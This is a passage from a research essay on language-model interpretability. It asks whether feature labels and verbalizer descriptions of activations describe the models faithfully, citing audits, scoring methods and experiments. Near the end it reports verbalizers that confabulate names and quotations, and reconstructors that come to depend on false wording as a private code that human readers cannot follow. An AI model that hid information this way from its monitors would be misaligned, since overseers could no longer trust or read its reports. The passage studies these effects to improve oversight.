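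Anyone with the model's weights can compute the effect instead. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, estimates from the model's gradients got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where removal had an effect. Predictions from a linear fit to the activations were right in only 17 to 35 per cent, probably because they often implied no change. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

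A label written from texts on which a feature fires is based on even less information than these fits, so the explainer is not at fault if the label doesn't describe the feature's effects. It is the reader who assumes that a feature that fires on text about business will make the model produce text about business.

### Words that work although they look wrong

Faithful labels can also be unexpected. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, until using it to request a kind of answer produced a single sentence. When they then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

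The suggestion looked like a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

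Sensible words sometimes failed. For an invented word that produced long answers, Gemma offered "detailed", which most people would accept at once, but asking for a detailed answer didn't make the replies any longer. "Lengthy" achieved only 13 per cent of the intended increase. (The invented word itself achieved only 36 per cent, so Gemma may have had trouble writing more.)

Most of the single words had weak effects. Across seven invented words, Gemma's first synonym produced on average 25 per cent of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 83 per cent for a longer description that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. We would expect such a large gain from extra words if the synonyms were compressed labels. The claim that people would find "lack" unrelated to brevity is also the researchers' judgement. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess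 that something should be missing from it.

These tests concern what an invented word does, not when a feature fires, but they show that a description can accurately describe a model's behaviour even if no observer would have chosen it. How good such a description is depends on who reads it. "Lack" is a fairly good one-word description of the invented word for Gemma, but most people could predict little from it. The scorers that rank feature labels are also language models, so some of the labels they prefer may rely on associations that human readers don't share.

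## What audits of label errors have found

Some researchers have sorted labelling errors by kind. This seems the most direct way to find out how many labels are compressed and how many are expected, but an audit can count only the errors that fit its categories.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort every feature of their Gemma 2 9B SAE into five categories, using a system called DECODE. The table gives the totals from each researcher's session.

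| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture what the firing texts share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The feature fires on mixed texts with no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
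| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The sorting took each expert about two hours. The expert first compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits, then judged whether the labels from three explainers matched the texts on which a feature fires. If they didn't, the expert decided what had gone wrong. Each expert chose a final category by hand for only 85 to 106 features. A classifier trained on those choices, together with cut-offs on the label scores, sorted the rest.

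On these figures, 45 to 51 per cent of features have good labels, and noisy activation makes up 84 to 89 per cent of the failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that most errors come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainers' prompts.

The totals are less reliable than their similarity suggests. To check them, one of the authors and Claude Opus 4.8 separately sorted the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The author then read Claude's reasons and chose each feature's final category. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five categories and so gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The single sessions scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the 0.36 of a rule that needed no human judgement. The three experts combined scored 0.62.

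The experts' own choices scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The group therefore did better mainly because its members had together categorized all 233 features by hand. The classifier may do better on ordinary features, because the system had picked ambiguous ones for the experts to judge. But software chose the category for more than 99 per cent of the features in the table. Expert 2 found six cases of missed syntax by hand, and software expanded these to 1,187. The experts disagreed mainly about whether features were well explained or noisy, and the main result depends on that distinction.

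### Where an expected label would end up

Kim and colleagues define both of the explainer's failures, missed syntax and missed context, as omissions. Neither category shows whether the label also claimed something false.

An expert sorting the invented algebra feature with the label "plural nouns" would choose missed context, because the label leaves out algebra. If the label were "mathematical reasoning", the expert would choose missed syntax, because that label leaves out the plural nouns. This would be correct, but the record wouldn't show that most of the firing texts contain no reasoning. GPT-5's label for the "Hates" feature would probably end up in the same category. The 27 explainer failures in the reference set (16 of missed syntax and 11 of missed context) could therefore include both compressed and expected labels, and someone would have to reread the labels to separate them.

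Other expected labels might not count as failures. The experts compared labels with firing texts, which can't show that a label is too broad. The labels of a well-explained feature are supposed to separate firing texts from silent ones, but the main evidence that they did was the label scores, which Expert 1 disregarded and Expert 3 hardly used. Expert 3 wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which would have helped expose overly broad labels.

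The experts also judged three labels at once, one from each explainer, and counted a pattern as missed only if none of the three mentioned it. A false label from one explainer could therefore go uncounted when another had found the pattern, so the share of single labels with an explainer failure is probably higher than the 5 to 9 per cent of features that the table implies.

Reading the labels before the texts can also affect the verdict. Expert 2 looked first at the phrases the explainers had in common. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert then looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted", and accepted the labels. The same happened with two more features. The other two experts read the texts first and had no such reversals.

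In that example, starting from the label made the expert too strict. With expected labels, being too lenient would matter more, because a reader who starts from a plausible idea may find it in ambiguous texts. Expert 1 risked this mistake with a feature whose texts suggested no concept. The explainers' consensus label was "careful examination of records", and the expert reread the texts with that phrase in mind, found several mismatches and rejected it. This may be the closest example of an expected label in the case study, since the phrase sounds sensible but doesn't fit. If the expert then found no other pattern, the feature would have counted as noisy, and the error would have been attributed to the SAE even though an explainer made up the label.

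### Patterns that the experts may not have seen

"No coherent pattern" means a person saw no pattern. A feature with a regular pattern that people have no word for would look noisy to an expert with a minute to spend on it. Expert 3 said surface patterns were easier to miss than patterns of meaning, so this category may also include some features that follow spelling or punctuation. Kim and colleagues accept that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own. If a feature has three clear meanings and its label gives only one, the feature is coherent and the label is compressed.

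Roughly 45 per cent of features were classified as noisy, but an unknown share of these may follow a pattern. Showing new readers example texts instead of a label, as suggested for the "days of the week" neuron, would help estimate that share.

The experts also blamed the SAE for some features that a slightly longer label could describe. Expert 1 compared a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with another that fires only on "state". Each feature's labels were faithful when considered alone, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". The expert judged the boundary arbitrary and called the pair an incoherent split.

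Most arbitrary boundaries would take a long list to describe, but this one can be described as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". Without the exception, the label would be a compressed label, much like those that had an "except" added in the notes McCann studied. The SAE may still have divided the words badly, since a researcher who wanted to find every "sta" word would need both features. That is a problem with the features, though, and the longer label would still tell a reader when the first one fires.

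### Separating a bad label from a messy feature

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate the two faults with measurements. Their method gives each label four scores:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts that fit the label. If P is the chance that one of them activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, the score is |2P − 1|, so 0 means that the feature doesn't distinguish them.
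- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates existing texts for whether they fit the label, and the same formula compares those that do with those that don't.
- **Purity.** This is high when the texts that activate the feature most strongly all fit the label, and it falls when other texts activate it too.
- **Faithfulness.** This measures whether changing the feature's value makes the model write more about the label's subject, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere.

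One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". New texts about belts don't activate it much, so its clarity is low. In existing texts, strong activations come with the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. Puri and colleagues attribute the low clarity to the label. Another feature's label describes its main concept but has low purity, which they attribute to the feature having several meanings.

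They tested about 1,000 features of each kind from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares Neuronpedia's labels with labels they generated themselves.

| Features | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, about 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, about 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
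| SAE, about 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, about 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The SAE features are purer than the neurons, but their labels are less clear. Many of the features score low on clarity but moderate or high on responsiveness and purity, as "belt" does. Clarity is even lower in the larger SAE, probably because its features are more specific and a label has to be more exact to activate them.

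On the smaller SAE, the new labels raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57. The difference must come mostly from the labels, because the SAE was the same. The comparison may slightly favor the new labels, since Puri and colleagues had used their own method to improve the prompt. Showing the explainer 50 texts instead of 5 made less difference, raising clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. However, all the texts came from the 1,000 that activated the feature most strongly, so the larger sample was hardly more varied.

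"Belt" looks like a compressed label, because adding two words would correct it. The explainer's instructions could also have caused the error. In their main prompt, Puri and colleagues tell the explainer to concentrate on the marked words, ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary, and use very few words. If only "belt" was marked, an explainer following these instructions would write "belt" regardless of what it expected the feature to do.

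The scores are less helpful when a label is simply wrong. "Mathematical reasoning" would have low purity because most of the texts that activate the invented feature don't fit it. Someone relying on the scores might conclude that the feature has several meanings, when it has a simple pattern that the label doesn't describe. Trying a second label would help, because if "plural nouns in algebra" had high purity on the same texts, the problem would be the first label.

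*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe features, using existing labels as the correct answers. The researchers then audited 100 of its descriptions that a judge model had scored zero. The existing label was at fault in about 44 per cent of cases, and the trained model had made an ordinary mistake in 27 per cent. The rest involved rarely active features or errors by the judge. The researchers divided the faulty labels into those that partly mischaracterised the texts that activate the feature and those that did so completely.

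An expected label could go in either group, but the audit covered only cases where the new description disagreed with the old label. If both models had written the same expected label, the judge would have given it a good score and nobody would have examined it.

### Names and quotations that aren't in the text

Invented claims are easier to spot in descriptions of whole activations, because an auditor can check many of the claims against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split their verbalizer's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into claims, judge each one and sort it by how specific it was. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

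| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | It mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, the verbalizer falsely described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

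Someone who had to shorten that text would keep the subject and leave out the names and quotations, producing a vague but true summary. The verbalizer instead includes names and quotations that are wrong about three times in four. A shortage of words can't explain why it includes them, because leaving them out would save words. The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* are the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so a reader who knew only that a text was about Korean historical records might well expect it to mention them.

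The verbalizer may have learned this habit in the warm start. The prompt for those first descriptions invited Claude to include specific examples from the text. Claude could see the text and quote it accurately, but the verbalizer has only the activation. It has learned that descriptions contain names and quotations, and it may supply likely ones when the activation doesn't contain the real ones.

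*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers some evidence that specific facts are often missing from a model's activations. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true, but recurrence is a weaker check on expected claims, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and could prompt the same guess each time.

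### Whether a false detail can carry information

An important weakness of the argument from word-saving is that compression can produce false statements when the aim is to approximate. Someone who gives a town's population as 50,000 when it is 49,300 has said something false but useful. "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" might be the nearest short phrase to an activation that represents an official Korean chronicle. The deletion experiment fits this account, since removing related false claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, though the trend was noisy.

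*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also fits this pattern. The text in the example says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are false, but the description is right that the text is about somebody's real name, and the last two names are spelled somewhat like "Grizzell". An observer guessing from the subject alone would have no reason to choose those endings.

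Lek and colleagues scored how useful descriptions were separately from whether the text supported their claims. In four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. However, a separate language model that saw only the descriptions answered 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the texts correctly. When Lek and colleagues trained verbalizers themselves, the descriptions became more useful but less accurate as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

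However, single details seem to matter little. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in turn and rebuilt the activation from the altered description. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 8 per cent.

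*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar experiment. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation better with its own description than with a description of a different activation. But when the alternative was a fluent copy of the original description with one claim changed to something absent from the text, the original matched better in only 60 per cent of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 7 points. The experiment treats the original descriptions as true, although they probably contained false claims too. The result therefore shows that one claim has little effect on the match, but it is weaker evidence about whether the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

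Several details may matter together even if changing any one of them has little effect. For example, "Joseon", "Jungjong" and "Sillok" all point to Korean history, so if one changes, the other two still convey the subject. Dingeto found that reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden.

False wording can also work as a code that helps a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together but not a human reader. Dingeto trained small verbalizers and reconstructors on template stories whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on it much less, though it still used the true claims.

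A better test is whether verbalizers can drop false claims without becoming less useful. Lek and colleagues tried this by changing the reward. The usual reward depends on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the description is "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but the best guess is their average, which is the same for left and right as for all four directions, so the reward doesn't rise. They instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. "Horizontal" helps remove the noise because it rules out up and down.

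| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual reward | With the new reward | Classification accuracy, usual reward | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The share of bad claims fell by 9 to 17 points, while classification accuracy hardly changed. Scores for predicting the target model's behaviour fell slightly for Qwen and Apertus and rose for Gemma. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports changes that reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, partly by giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and positions. At least some of the invented details were therefore unnecessary. Most claims in Lek and colleagues' improved descriptions were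 still unsupported, though some of those may be useful approximations.

The same reasoning suggests a test for feature labels with more than one clause. An auditor could delete a false clause and measure how well a reader predicts the feature from what remains. If the predictions get worse, the clause was a useful approximation, and the need to keep the label short could explain the error. If they stay the same or improve, that need can't explain the error, because a shorter label would have done at least as well. An auditor could start with the second "buff" label, deleting "spatial or temporal separation" and keeping "buff" and "Buffy".
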